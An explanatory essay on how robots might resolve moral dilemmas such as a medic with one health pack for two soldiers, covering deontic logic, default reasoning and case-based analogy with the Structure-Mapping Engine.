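# Resolving robot moral dilemmas by analogy with past cases

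## Robots, moral dilemmas and reasoning from past cases

Researchers in machine ethics try to give machines some ability to tell right actions from wrong ones. An example from the RAIR Lab, the artificial intelligence and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, shows one of the field's harder problems. A robot medic has a duty to treat every injured soldier, but it finds two and has only one health pack, so it cannot treat both. One proposal is that the robot should look for a similar case that people have already decided and apply the same decision.

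A robot facing a moral dilemma should at least not stall. In the old philosophical story, Buridan's donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu showed the same problem in a staged demonstration, where a robot with very simple ethics dithered over which of two humans to save and saved neither.

The Rensselaer robot, which lives in a simulated world, does better. It recognises that its duties conflict and looks for a creative way out, such as cutting the kit in half, which it does if half a kit is enough for each soldier. If it finds no way out, it makes itself choose, but that choice could be arbitrary. Past cases might give the robot a reason for its choice.

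### Proof and conflicting duties

Some designers would like a robot to settle moral questions by deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if the library closes at six on Fridays, and today is Friday, then the library closes at six today. Further facts about the library can change that conclusion only by showing that one of the premises is false.

Deduction about duties needs deontic logic, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), if you are obligated to return your friend's car by noon, then failing to do so is impermissible. The obligation operator is enough to define the other two. If O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", then *p* is forbidden when O(not-*p*) holds and permitted when it does not.

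Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, propose that a robot should do only what it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. This appeals to people who expect robots in hospitals and on battlefields, because an engineer can check each proof line by line and the robot never acts without one.

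The health pack makes trouble for this policy. Call the soldiers Adams and Baker. From "treat every injured soldier" and "Adams is injured", the robot can prove that it must treat Adams. The same rule gives it an equally good proof that it must treat Baker. Neither proof contains a mistake, and there is still one pack. (With a few more principles of deontic logic, the clash becomes an outright contradiction.)

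A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent has two or more obligations and cannot meet them all. For example, someone has promised to speak at a friend's wedding, but their father goes into hospital that morning. Philosophers often reserve the term for conflicts in which neither obligation overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The duty to protect people from harm so plainly overrides the duty to repay what one owes that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* counts the case as a conflict but not a genuine dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student whose case is harder to dismiss. The student wanted to fight the Germans, whose offensive had killed his brother, but he was also his mother's one consolation in life.

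The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to resolving dilemmas by ranking the rules so that the higher one always wins. First, it is hard to believe that any fixed ranking is right, because preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise when the harm is grave and the promise trivial, but less when the harm is trivial and the promise important. Second, a ranking doesn't help when the same rule produces both duties, because a rule cannot override itself. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical. The best-known comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live.

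The health pack case is also symmetrical, since there is nothing to rank between Adams and Baker. In the Tufts University release *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), by contrast, a robot medic is carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it meets a Marine with a fractured leg. Its order conflicts with a duty to help the wounded, so a ranking might at least help there.

A reasonable reply is that a symmetrical case is less terrible than it looks. If two people are drowning and a swimmer can save only one, few of us think she does wrong, whichever one she saves. Her duty is to save one or the other. On this view, the robot fails only if it treats neither soldier, and it doesn't need a precedent to break the tie.

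I think the reply works for the bare example but much less well for real cases in the field, where casualties differ. Adams may be bleeding faster, while Baker is nearer, or is more likely to live if the robot treats him. The rule "treat every injured soldier" doesn't cover these differences. Earlier decisions about scarce help might show whether they matter, and how much.

### Precedent and analogy

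A precedent is a past case stored with its facts, its verdict and sometimes the reason for the verdict. For example, if a girl was allowed to stay up until ten when she turned twelve, her brother can cite that decision when he turns twelve. A system that reasons from precedents draws on a collection of them called a case base.

Lawyers distinguish following a precedent from arguing by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent when the new case is the same as the old one in all relevant respects, and argues by analogy when the new case is only similar. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* stresses that a legal precedent binds even a judge who thinks it mistaken, whereas an analogy helps a judge to make the best decision now. Individuals rarely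 bind themselves as courts do. They treat their past decisions as a short cut to the right answer and reopen any they come to doubt. A designer has to choose whether a robot should treat past decisions as binding or as a short cut it can reconsider.

An argument by analogy starts from a decided case, the base case, and applies it to a new one, the target case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) it has this form:

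1. The base case is similar to the target case in certain known respects.
2. The base case has some further feature *Q*.
3. Therefore the target case also has *Q*, or something like *Q*.

Suppose the medic's case base contains a lifeguard who could reach only one of two struggling swimmers. She went to the one already going under, and reviewers judged that she had acted rightly. The lifeguard corresponds to the robot, the swimmers to the soldiers, her single trip to the single health pack, and going under to bleeding heavily. If Adams is bleeding heavily and Baker is not, the analogy supports treating Adams.

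The premises of this argument can all be true and its conclusion false, so it is not deductive. Perhaps Adams will die with or without the pack, while Baker will live only if he gets it. The lifeguard could still save her swimmer, and once we know of that difference, the argument for Adams fails.

Reasoning by analogy also differs from induction over many cases. A researcher who collected a thousand rescues, found that rescuers nearly always went to the person in greater danger, and predicted the next rescue from that pattern would be using induction. The analogy with the lifeguard relies on only one case. Aristotle described two ways of arguing from so few. His argument from example uses a general statement: the Thebans' war on the Phocians was an evil, so war on neighbours is an evil, so the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans. His argument from likeness moves between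 similar cases without first securing agreement to the general statement. Whether a moral analogy can work without a general statement is still disputed, and the question matters to casuistry, the tradition of settling moral questions by comparison with clear cases.

Resemblance alone is not enough either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. In the medic's case, the fact that the lifeguard and the robot both carry a red cross should count for nothing.

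Courts constantly have to decide which similarities between cases are relevant. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee the harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift and a crane are more alike on the surface than either is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the relevant feature was the chance to inspect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, which suggests that such judgements will be hard to automate.

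### Where cases fit in machine ethics

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 48 machines that had been built, or at least described in enough detail to build. It covers machines that use moral knowledge in reaching a decision, which the philosopher James Moor called explicit ethical agents. Moor distinguished these from machines that merely have moral effects and from machines whose designers made them safe, such as an autopilot. The robot medic is an explicit ethical agent. Moor's highest category, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness and free will, which the proposal about past cases does not require.

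Researchers usually sort these machines into three families, following a scheme that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach published in 2005.

In top-down systems, designers write in the moral rules or theory by hand. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe an aircraft controller with a ranked list of things to avoid hitting, and a household robot that scores each possible action from −5 to 5 against each of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and adds up the scores. People can inspect such systems easily, but somebody has to encode everything relevant in advance.

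Bottom-up systems take their behaviour from examples of human judgement, usually by machine learning. The largest collection of examples in the survey comes from the Moral Machine, a website that gathered over 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Learned systems cope better with new situations, but their decisions are hard to explain.

Hybrid approaches combine the two. Some use inductive logic programming, which extracts explicit rules from examples so that people can read what the machine has learned.

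Zhong and colleagues classify reasoning from cases as a bottom-up approach that relies on examples but does no learning. They also call it "noticeably outdated" because machine learning pursues the same goal and appears to scale better. This fairly describes where researchers' attention went, but it is a weaker argument against the method, since their survey also criticizes learned systems for being opaque. A robot that treats Adams because of the lifeguard case can at least cite that case, and a critic can then point out that the lifeguard's swimmer could be saved. The version that concerns the medic is a hybrid anyway, with hand-written rules for ordinary decisions and past cases for when the rules give no answer.

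### The proposal and how to test it

Put as a claim, the proposal is this: *when no proof settles what to do, a relevantly similar decided case can.*

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to build an alternative to analogy, in which the machine estimates what society would choose when principles do not lead to a decision. Selmer Bringsjord, who heads the Rensselaer work, would add more logic. He argued in *Teaching robots right from wrong* that no finite set of rules can anticipate every situation, and concluded that robots need deeper reasoning on board. Case bases have the same limit as rules, because no finite set of precedents covers every situation, so their usefulness depends on how far an analogy can safely be extended.

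Three research groups have done much of the work. At Northwestern University, Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues built MoralDM, a program that combines moral rules with analogies to decided cases. Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer worked with Matthias Scheutz's at Tufts and Bertram Malle's at Brown on a project that the US Office of Naval Research began funding in 2014. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the project's plan included a level of reasoning that blends deduction and analogy. At the University of Maryland, John Horty and colleagues study how earlier decisions constrain later ones. The Rensselaer design departs from the claim as stated above, because the robot tries analogy first and turns to the slower deontic logic only if analogy gives no confident conclusion (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*).

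It is easy to run together three questions about the proposal.

Reasoning from past cases may not yield an answer. The case base may hold nothing close to the medic's situation, or it may hold conflicting cases, such as the lifeguard's and that of a surgeon who rightly passed over the worst casualty to save one with better chances. Engineers can measure how often this happens by running the system. Yielding an answer is a low standard, though, because flipping a coin would always meet it.

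Whether people reason this way is a question for psychology. In the same Tufts release, Malle says it matters because designers of a robot that deals with people first need to understand how moral competence works in people. If soldiers themselves think in precedents, they may find the medic's explanation easier to follow and to challenge, though they could still all be making the same mistake.

There is no agreed standard for judging whether the robot's answer is right. An experimenter can compare its verdicts with those of a majority of volunteers, but that measures agreement, and a case base passes on the errors of whoever decided its cases. Deduction offers some help. The RAIR Lab's *Analogico-Deductive Reasoning (ADR)* describes using analogy to supply a hypothesis and deduction to confirm or refute it. For the medic, deduction could reject a verdict that breaks a firm rule, such as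 one that leaves both soldiers untreated. It could not confirm that Adams should have the pack, because the robot turned to the lifeguard case only after proof had failed to choose between the two men.

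## How deductive proof fails in a moral dilemma

Under Bringsjord and colleagues' policy, a robot should do only what it can prove permissible. It must also perform every action that is obligatory for it, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions", and most of the difficulty with the policy comes from these ties and conflicts.

### What the policy offers

The main attraction of deductive proof is that it can give engineers more reason to trust a robot than testing does. A robot may pass every test and still misbehave the next day, but a proof rules that out if its premises are true and the software applies the logic correctly. Bringsjord and colleagues also point out that moral philosophers already work by stating principles and drawing inferences from them, so a logic can stay close to the way they argue. Using proofs doesn't commit anyone to a particular moral theory either.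 A hospital could have its robots weigh costs and benefits when setting painkiller doses, but follow strict duties on mercy killing.

Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of an intensive care ward at night, with two robots on duty. One looks after a woman on life support and could end her life to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain and could delay a costly medication to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate ethical codes, from harshly utilitarian to benevolent, and try to prove from each that both patients get their care. The proof works only for the most benevolent code, so the overseers know which one to install. However, the example is easy in that the robots' duties never compete under that code, because each robot can look after its own patient without neglecting the other's.

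If the automated reasoning gives no verdict, the robot must consult humans, and it suspends its behaviour until they answer. This is sensible if nothing gets worse in the meantime, but a robot medic with two bleeding soldiers would leave both untreated while it waited.

### From one health pack to a contradiction

The proofs for the soldiers Adams and Baker contradict each other only if we add two further principles, both of which sound harmless. *A* means "the robot treats Adams" and *B* means "the robot treats Baker". O means "it is obligatory that", as before, and C means "the robot can bring it about that".

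1. O(*A*), because Adams is injured and the robot must treat every injured soldier.
2. O(*B*), because Baker is injured too.
3. Not C(*A* and *B*), because there is only one health pack.
4. If O(*A*) and O(*B*), then O(*A* and *B*). Two obligations combine into one.
5. If O(*A* and *B*), then C(*A* and *B*). Ought implies can.
6. O(*A* and *B*), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. C(*A* and *B*), from 5 and 6, which contradicts 3.

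Philosophers call the principle in line 4 agglomeration. The derivation follows one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the medic's case filled in.

In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The robot has now proved that it can treat both soldiers. It follows that either it can treat both or it may abandon both, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. But the robot has also proved that it cannot treat both, which leaves only the other half, that it may abandon both. The same steps would prove any other sentence. A policy of doing only what it can prove permissible therefore no longer restrains the robot, because it can prove that anything is permissible.

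This problem also has a version stated entirely in terms of duties, which Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call deontic explosion. If something is both obligatory and forbidden, then everything is obligatory. A logic that allows conflicts between duties has to block that inference, and standard deontic logic doesn't.

A robot's rules can pass a consistency check before deployment and still conflict in a situation the robot meets later. The philosopher Ruth Marcus defines a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Treat every injured soldier" meets this definition because there is a possible world in which health packs never run out. A defence lawyer's duties to keep a client's confidences and to be candid with the court also meet it, because there is a possible world in which clients never commit perjury. The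 lawyer's two duties still conflict when a client lies on the stand, and the consistency check doesn't help the lawyer choose between them.

### What each repair costs

Bernard Williams, who argued that moral conflicts are real, rejected agglomeration. Without it, the robot keeps its duty to treat Adams and its duty to treat Baker, but has no duty to treat both. However, a robot that must clean a wound and must bandage it can no longer conclude that it must do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen considers Williams's solution too crude and makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can", so that duties combine when the agent can fulfil them together. The robot can then conclude that it must clean and bandage the wound, but not that it must treat both Adams and Baker, which is impossible.

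The contradiction can still be derived without agglomeration or "ought implies can", using two other principles. One is an axiom of standard deontic logic, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The other is a carry-over principle, that if doing one thing necessarily involves doing another, a duty to do the first carries with it a duty to do the second. With a single pack, treating Baker necessarily involves not treating Adams, so the duty to treat Baker carries with it a duty not to treat Adams. Since the robot also has a duty to treat Adams, treating Adams is both obligatory and forbidden.

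A common response is to drop the carry-over principle, which has other problems too. Treating a wounded man requires that there be a wounded man, so the principle seems to imply that he ought to be wounded, which is a form of the Good Samaritan paradox. But a robot can hardly plan without a similar principle. If the medic must give a drug that is in a locked cabinet, it has to be able to conclude that it must open the cabinet.

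Other philosophers, among them E. J. Lemmon, took dilemmas to show that "ought" does not always imply "can". This may be right about people, since it fits the guilt that many feel after a forced choice, whichever option they chose. For a robot's controller, however, it means that some obligations remain in force even though no plan can satisfy them.

Dropping the axiom that no act is both obligatory and forbidden would do the most damage. Lemmon himself remarked that without it a deontic logic has nothing left but truisms and paradoxes. It would also directly weaken the policy, since a proof that an action is obligatory would no longer show that the action is not forbidden.

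Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist keep all the principles and argue that the robot never had both duties, only a duty to treat one soldier or the other. This removes the contradiction, but somebody has to rewrite the rule, and the new rule doesn't specify which soldier to treat. All these repairs can keep the robot from proving nonsense, but none lets it prove whether it should treat Adams or Baker.

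### Five failures

Conflict between rules, as in the case of the lawyer with the lying client, is only one way proof can leave a robot without an answer. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a subtler one, which Bringsjord and colleagues treat as a serious challenge to their own approach. Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not perform it. In standard deontic logic, it follows both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, although most people would see no dilemma here. The fault is in the logic, and fixing it requires a better logic for situations in which someone has already failed in a duty. Robots will need such a logic because they will work with people who fail in their duties.

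Sometimes no rule applies. Suppose a hospital's code lists procedures as permitted or forbidden, and a doctor asks the robot to help with one that is not listed. The robot can prove neither that helping is permissible nor that it is forbidden. Thomas Hill calls this kind of omission in a moral theory a "gap". Under the policy, the robot does not help because it lacks a proof. A designer could add a rule that whatever the robot cannot prove forbidden is permitted, but then the robot would be permitted to do anything the code's writers forgot to forbid.

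In a tie, the rules support two options equally. If the medic's rule is "treat as many injured soldiers as you can", and Adams and Baker are in the same condition, the robot may be able to prove that treating either is permissible. It would still have no reason to start with one rather than the other.

A rule may also contain a vague term. To show how expressive a robot's logic must be, Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which every robot ought to prevent any state of affairs that is *injurious* to a human. A tourniquet may save a soldier's life but cause him to lose his leg, so it is unclear whether applying it counts as injurious. The robot can prove that it must not apply the tourniquet only if it is given the premise that doing so is injurious, and the logic cannot determine whether that premise is true.

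Finally, the proof may not arrive in time. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) notes that every theorem prover for first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") faces a problem that Alonzo Church showed to be unsolvable. No program can tell, for every formula, whether a proof exists. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may otherwise run for ever, and a robot that is still searching cannot always tell which situation it is in. Some deontic logics avoid this, including the one in the intensive care example, but even a search that is certain to end may end too late for a patient who has four minutes to live. The 2006 paper, however, expected a robot's facts and rules to come to no more than four million formulas, and judged that provers could already handle sets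 of that size quickly enough.

### The robot that dithered

In the best-known experiment on a robot in a dilemma, the robot's options are tied. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the hole's location. Robot H, which stood in for a human, drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles but could not detect the hole.

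Robot A chose its moves by simulation rather than proof. Every half second it simulated about thirty possible next moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for itself and for H. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for H. In practice that meant driving into H's path, so that H swerved away from the hole. With a single H in the arena, A rescued it every time.

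The experimenters then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the trial 33 times. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account of the work, gives the full count:

| Outcome | Runs out of 33 |
|---|---|
| A rescued both | 3 |
| A rescued one | 16 |
| A rescued neither | 14 |

There was enough time to rescue one of the two robots. The videos showed that A sometimes started towards one, detected the other almost at once, turned towards it, and reached neither in time. When A did succeed, it was largely because the robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected one danger first and committed to that rescue before it detected the other.

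Winfield's team had deliberately left out any rule for breaking ties, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. That division of labour is reasonable, but the results suggest that almost any rule would have helped. A always succeeded when it had only one robot to rescue, so if it had picked one at random and stuck to its choice, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. The experiment is weaker evidence about conflicting rules, vague terms or gaps, where a quick and firm choice may be the wrong one.

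### The logicians' replies

The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer built its health-pack demonstration partly in response to Winfield's. The robot operates in PAGI World, a simulated two-dimensional environment, and reasons in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. According to the lab, the robot uses this logic to recognise a dilemma before it looks for a way out of it.

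Splitting the pack leaves the moral principles in the derivation above alone and removes the claim that the robot cannot treat both soldiers, which is the only line about supplies. If half a pack is enough for each man, that claim was false and there was never a dilemma. If half a pack is useless, the claim stands and the robot forces itself to choose. This ends its indecision but leaves it unable to explain to Baker's family why it chose Adams.

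Bringsjord and colleagues (2021) accept that ordinary proof is not enough in a moral dilemma, writing that logic-based agents cannot resolve dilemmas unless they can adjudicate between incompatible arguments. For that they want defeasible reasoning, in which an agent can withdraw a conclusion when it meets a stronger argument against it. Moral rules seem suited to this kind of reasoning. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) say it is commonly understood that ethical rules are defaults, meaning that they tolerate exceptions.

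John Horty, the Maryland philosopher, has worked out such a logic in detail. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply it to a simulated robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and if the robot drives onto the bridge while someone is in its way, it pushes that person off. The robot has two default rules:

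- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

The dilemma arises when one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, between the robot and the water. The robot cannot both wait and rescue the drowning person.

Horty's method is to find a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could act on. Within a candidate set, a rule is *triggered* if its "if" part holds. It is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of the set's rules together imply that its conclusion is false. It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts its own, given the facts. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A set is acceptable, or "proper", if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it.

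Suppose rescuing has priority over waiting. The set containing only the "wait" rule is not proper, because the "rescue" rule is triggered, ranks higher and contradicts it. The set containing both rules is not proper either, because their conclusions cannot both hold, so each rule is conflicted. Only the set containing just the "rescue" rule is proper, so the robot goes to the drowning person. The robot can also explain that it had a reason to wait but a stronger reason to act. No contradiction arises, because the robot never concludes that it must wait.

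Without the priority, the method finds two proper sets, one for waiting and one for rescuing. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* offers two ways to derive obligations from such a result, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The robot ought to do either whatever at least one proper set supports, which gives it conflicting duties, or only what every proper set supports, which removes the conflict. If neither Adams nor Baker has priority, the second option requires only that the robot treat one or the other. Baum and colleagues have their robot pick one of the proper sets at random.

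The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the priorities come from. In the bridge example, the designers assume a priority that few people would object to, but a fixed ranking of "keep promises" against "prevent harm" would be much harder to defend. Baum and colleagues want the robot to learn its rules and priorities from a "moral judge", a person or program that observes a wrong decision and states what the robot should have done and why. They had not yet evaluated the method when they published it. A judgement about a particular situation, with its reason attached, is very close to a precedent, and Horty himself has studied how past decisions can determine priorities among reasons.

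### Where past cases could help

Past cases are naturally suited to resolving conflicts between rules. If a review board has already decided that a medic was right to interrupt a delivery to stop a soldier's bleeding, the robot has some evidence about which duty prevails when the bleeding is urgent and the delivery can wait. The decision is more specific than a ranking of the two rules because it includes the circumstances. Cases would not fix Chisholm's puzzle about Jones, where people already agree on the answer but the logic fails to produce it.

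Vague terms may suit the method even better. Suppose earlier reviewers judged that a tourniquet that saved a soldier's life was not injurious, although he lost his leg. If a robot finds its own situation similar enough, it can add "this tourniquet is not injurious" to its premises and continue reasoning deductively. The conclusion is no more certain than the comparison with the earlier tourniquet, but the engineer knows which step to question.

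When no rule applies, the robot might be guided by a similar procedure that the hospital has already approved. This departs from Bringsjord and colleagues' stated policy, since the robot would be acting on a permission it has not proved. A designer could restore the proof by adding a rule that whatever was permitted in a relevantly similar case is permitted now. The difficulty would then mostly be deciding what counts as "relevantly similar", a term as vague as "injurious". Asking a human is still safer when there is time, and each answer would be stored with its facts and reasons as a new precedent in the case base.

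When two options are truly tied, a robot doesn't need a precedent to choose whom to save, because the only mistake it can make is to delay. Past cases could still show which ways of breaking a tie people accept. Soldiers might tolerate a robot that treats whoever it reaches first but object to one that always treats the officer.

Shortage of time is the most doubtful of the five. Looking up a stored verdict can be quicker than searching for a proof, which is presumably why the Rensselaer design tries analogy before its slower logic. But finding the right case and comparing it with the present one also takes time. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot work through likely emergencies in advance, when it has time for a long search, and store the results. In the field, the robot would then only need to recognise which of those emergencies it was in.

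## How an analogy carries a verdict from one case to another

A robot that looks for a relevantly similar case needs a way to measure similarity. Counting the features that two cases share works badly for analogies. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, gives the example of comparing a battery with a reservoir. The comparison helps because both store potential energy and release it to provide power. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be no weaker if their shapes differed.

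Gentner, a psychologist, proposed in her theory of structure mapping that analogy aligns the relations between things and gives less weight to surface features. MoralDM, developed by researchers at Northwestern, uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on her theory, to compare moral cases.

### Objects, attributes and relations

The theory treats a case as a set of statements about objects, also called entities. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A first-order relation links two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in "the sun attracts the planet, and this *causes* the planet to revolve around it". A reason for a verdict is also a higher-order relation, since "she should save him because he is going under" links one statement to another.

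An analogy pairs objects in the base case with objects in the target case. Each item can have at most one partner (the one-to-one constraint). If an analogy pairs two statements, it must also pair the things they link, in the same roles. For example, an analogy that pairs "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus" must pair the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus.

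These constraints usually leave several possible pairings. Gentner's systematicity principle favours statements that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. For example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people who hear that an atom is like the solar system carry over the difference in mass and not the difference in temperature. Mass is connected to attraction and motion (if the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it), while temperature is connected to neither.

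The principle depends only on the form of the statements, not on what they are about. Gentner chose this so that people could learn things from an analogy that they would not have found plausible beforehand. But it also means the theory gives a death no more weight in itself than the colour of a coat. A moral consideration gets extra weight only if the person who describes the case connects it to other statements.

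### Projecting a verdict onto the health-pack case

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) presents a program that implements the theory. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's current version. An invented triage case shows how it works.

Suppose a paramedic reached a motorway crash with one trauma kit and found two casualties, a driver and a passenger. She treated the driver. Reviewers judged that this was the correct choice, because he would have died sooner without treatment and the kit would save him. The robot now has one health pack, and Adams is bleeding faster than Baker. By coincidence, both the passenger and Adams have beards. In the lists below, "dies-sooner" means "would die sooner without treatment".

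| Motorway case (base) | Health-pack case (target) |
|---|---|
| has-only(paramedic, kit) | has-only(robot, pack) |
| bleeds-faster(driver, passenger) | bleeds-faster(Adams, Baker) |
| dies-sooner(driver, passenger) | dies-sooner(Adams, Baker) |
| causes(bleeds-faster, dies-sooner) | causes(bleeds-faster, dies-sooner) |
| saves(kit, driver) | saves(pack, Adams) |
| bearded(passenger) | bearded(Adams) |
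| should-treat(paramedic, driver) | |
| justifies(dies-sooner and saves, should-treat) | |

The engine first finds local matches by pairing statements that use the same relation or attribute, without checking whether the pairs fit together. Matching the "bleeds-faster" statements would pair the driver with Adams and the passenger with Baker. Matching the "bearded" statements would pair the passenger with Adams.

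Next, the engine groups the pairs into clusters called kernels that each satisfy both constraints. The largest kernel here contains the "causes" statements, the two statements inside each of them, and the pairings driver–Adams and passenger–Baker. The "saves", "has-only" and "bearded" statements each form a small kernel. The "bearded" kernel conflicts with the largest one because it pairs Adams with the passenger, and Adams cannot be paired with both the passenger and the driver.

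**Scores.** In the 1989 program, a pair of statements gets 0.5 for using the same relation, and passes 80% of its score down to the pairs inside it. An item that receives scores *a* and *b* from two sources ends up with 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Leaving out the program's other weights, the main scores are:

- The "causes" pair gets 0.5.
- The "bleeds-faster" and "dies-sooner" pairs each have 0.5 of their own and receive 0.4 from the "causes" pair, so each gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
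- Driver–Adams receives 0.56 from each of those two pairs and 0.4 from the "saves" pair, so it gets 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.88.
- Passenger–Adams receives only 0.4, from the beards.

This is how the program implements systematicity. The more matching structure there is above a pairing, the higher it scores.

The engine merges kernels by starting with the highest-scoring one and repeatedly adding the next best that does not conflict, until nothing more fits. The result pairs the driver with Adams, the passenger with Baker, the paramedic with the robot and the kit with the pack, for a total score of 5.63. A rival mapping built around the beards scores only 2.44. The current engine drops it because, by default, the engine discards any mapping that scores less than 80% of the best. Merging this way can miss the best combination, but it is much faster than trying every combination, and Forbus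 and a colleague found that it produced the same best mapping as an exhaustive search in 52 of 56 test analogies.

**Candidate inferences.** Finally, the engine looks for statements in the base case that have no partner in the target case but contain parts that do. The reviewers' reason is one of them. The engine copies it across and replaces each name with its partner:

> Adams would die sooner than Baker, and the pack would save Adams, which justifies the verdict that the robot should treat Adams.

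By the same procedure, the engine also infers that Baker has a beard, because the passenger had one.

A raw score of 5.63 is hard to interpret because long descriptions produce higher scores than short ones. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, divide the raw score by the score the target case gets when the engine compares it with itself. For the health-pack case, the self-comparison score is 6.18, so the normalised similarity is 0.91.

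The two cases can be about different subjects. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes a food convoy on its way to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 in the first camp would die. The program MoralDM can decide what to do by analogy with a road-safety budget, where moving the money would save 200 lives in one area but lose 50 in another. The stored decision was to leave the money where it was, so the program leaves the convoy on its route.

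### One changed fact

Suppose a scan shows that Adams will die even if he gets the pack. The robot deletes "the pack would save Adams" from its description of the case and records the statement as false. Nothing else changes, and the normalised similarity falls only from 0.91 to 0.89. But the reviewers' reason no longer applies, so the robot should probably turn to Baker.

The engine still projects the old verdict. Since "the kit would save the driver" now has no counterpart in the target case, the engine also infers that the pack would save Adams. Falkenhainer and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a comparison between water flowing through a pipe and heat passing along a metal bar. If the description of the bar doesn't mention any flow, the engine infers that there is one. This is how an analogy suggests something new in physics, but in the medic's case the inference that the pack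 would save Adams is false.

Blass and Forbus add a check for this. If a candidate inference is already known to be false in the target case, their program rejects the mapping and tries the next best one. If the check were applied to every part of the inference, it would stop the robot from using the motorway case as a reason to treat Adams.

This works only if the robot knows that the pack won't save Adams. If it has no information on the point, nothing contradicts the inference and the verdict rests on a guess. The reviewers must also have recorded that the kit would save the driver. If they left this out as too obvious to mention, the inference contains nothing false and the robot treats a man it cannot save. A strict check could also reject a good precedent over an irrelevant detail. In the original health-pack case, for example, one of the candidate inferences is false if the robot can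 see that Baker is clean-shaven.

A less drastic safeguard is to measure how far each inference goes beyond the match. Forbus and colleagues compute two scores. Support measures how much of the matched structure backs an inference, and extrapolation measures what share of the inference lies outside the match. Deleting the statement about saving Adams raises extrapolation, because the inference then has to supply that statement as well as the verdict. The researchers suggest that high extrapolation is welcome in brainstorming, but that low extrapolation may be better for comparing familiar situations of the same kind. A medic choosing between casualties would seem to need low extrapolation.

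### Why the verdict does not follow deductively

Like the lifeguard analogy, this one was not a proof, even before the scan. For example, a human medic with a second pack might be running towards Adams, in which case the robot should go to Baker.

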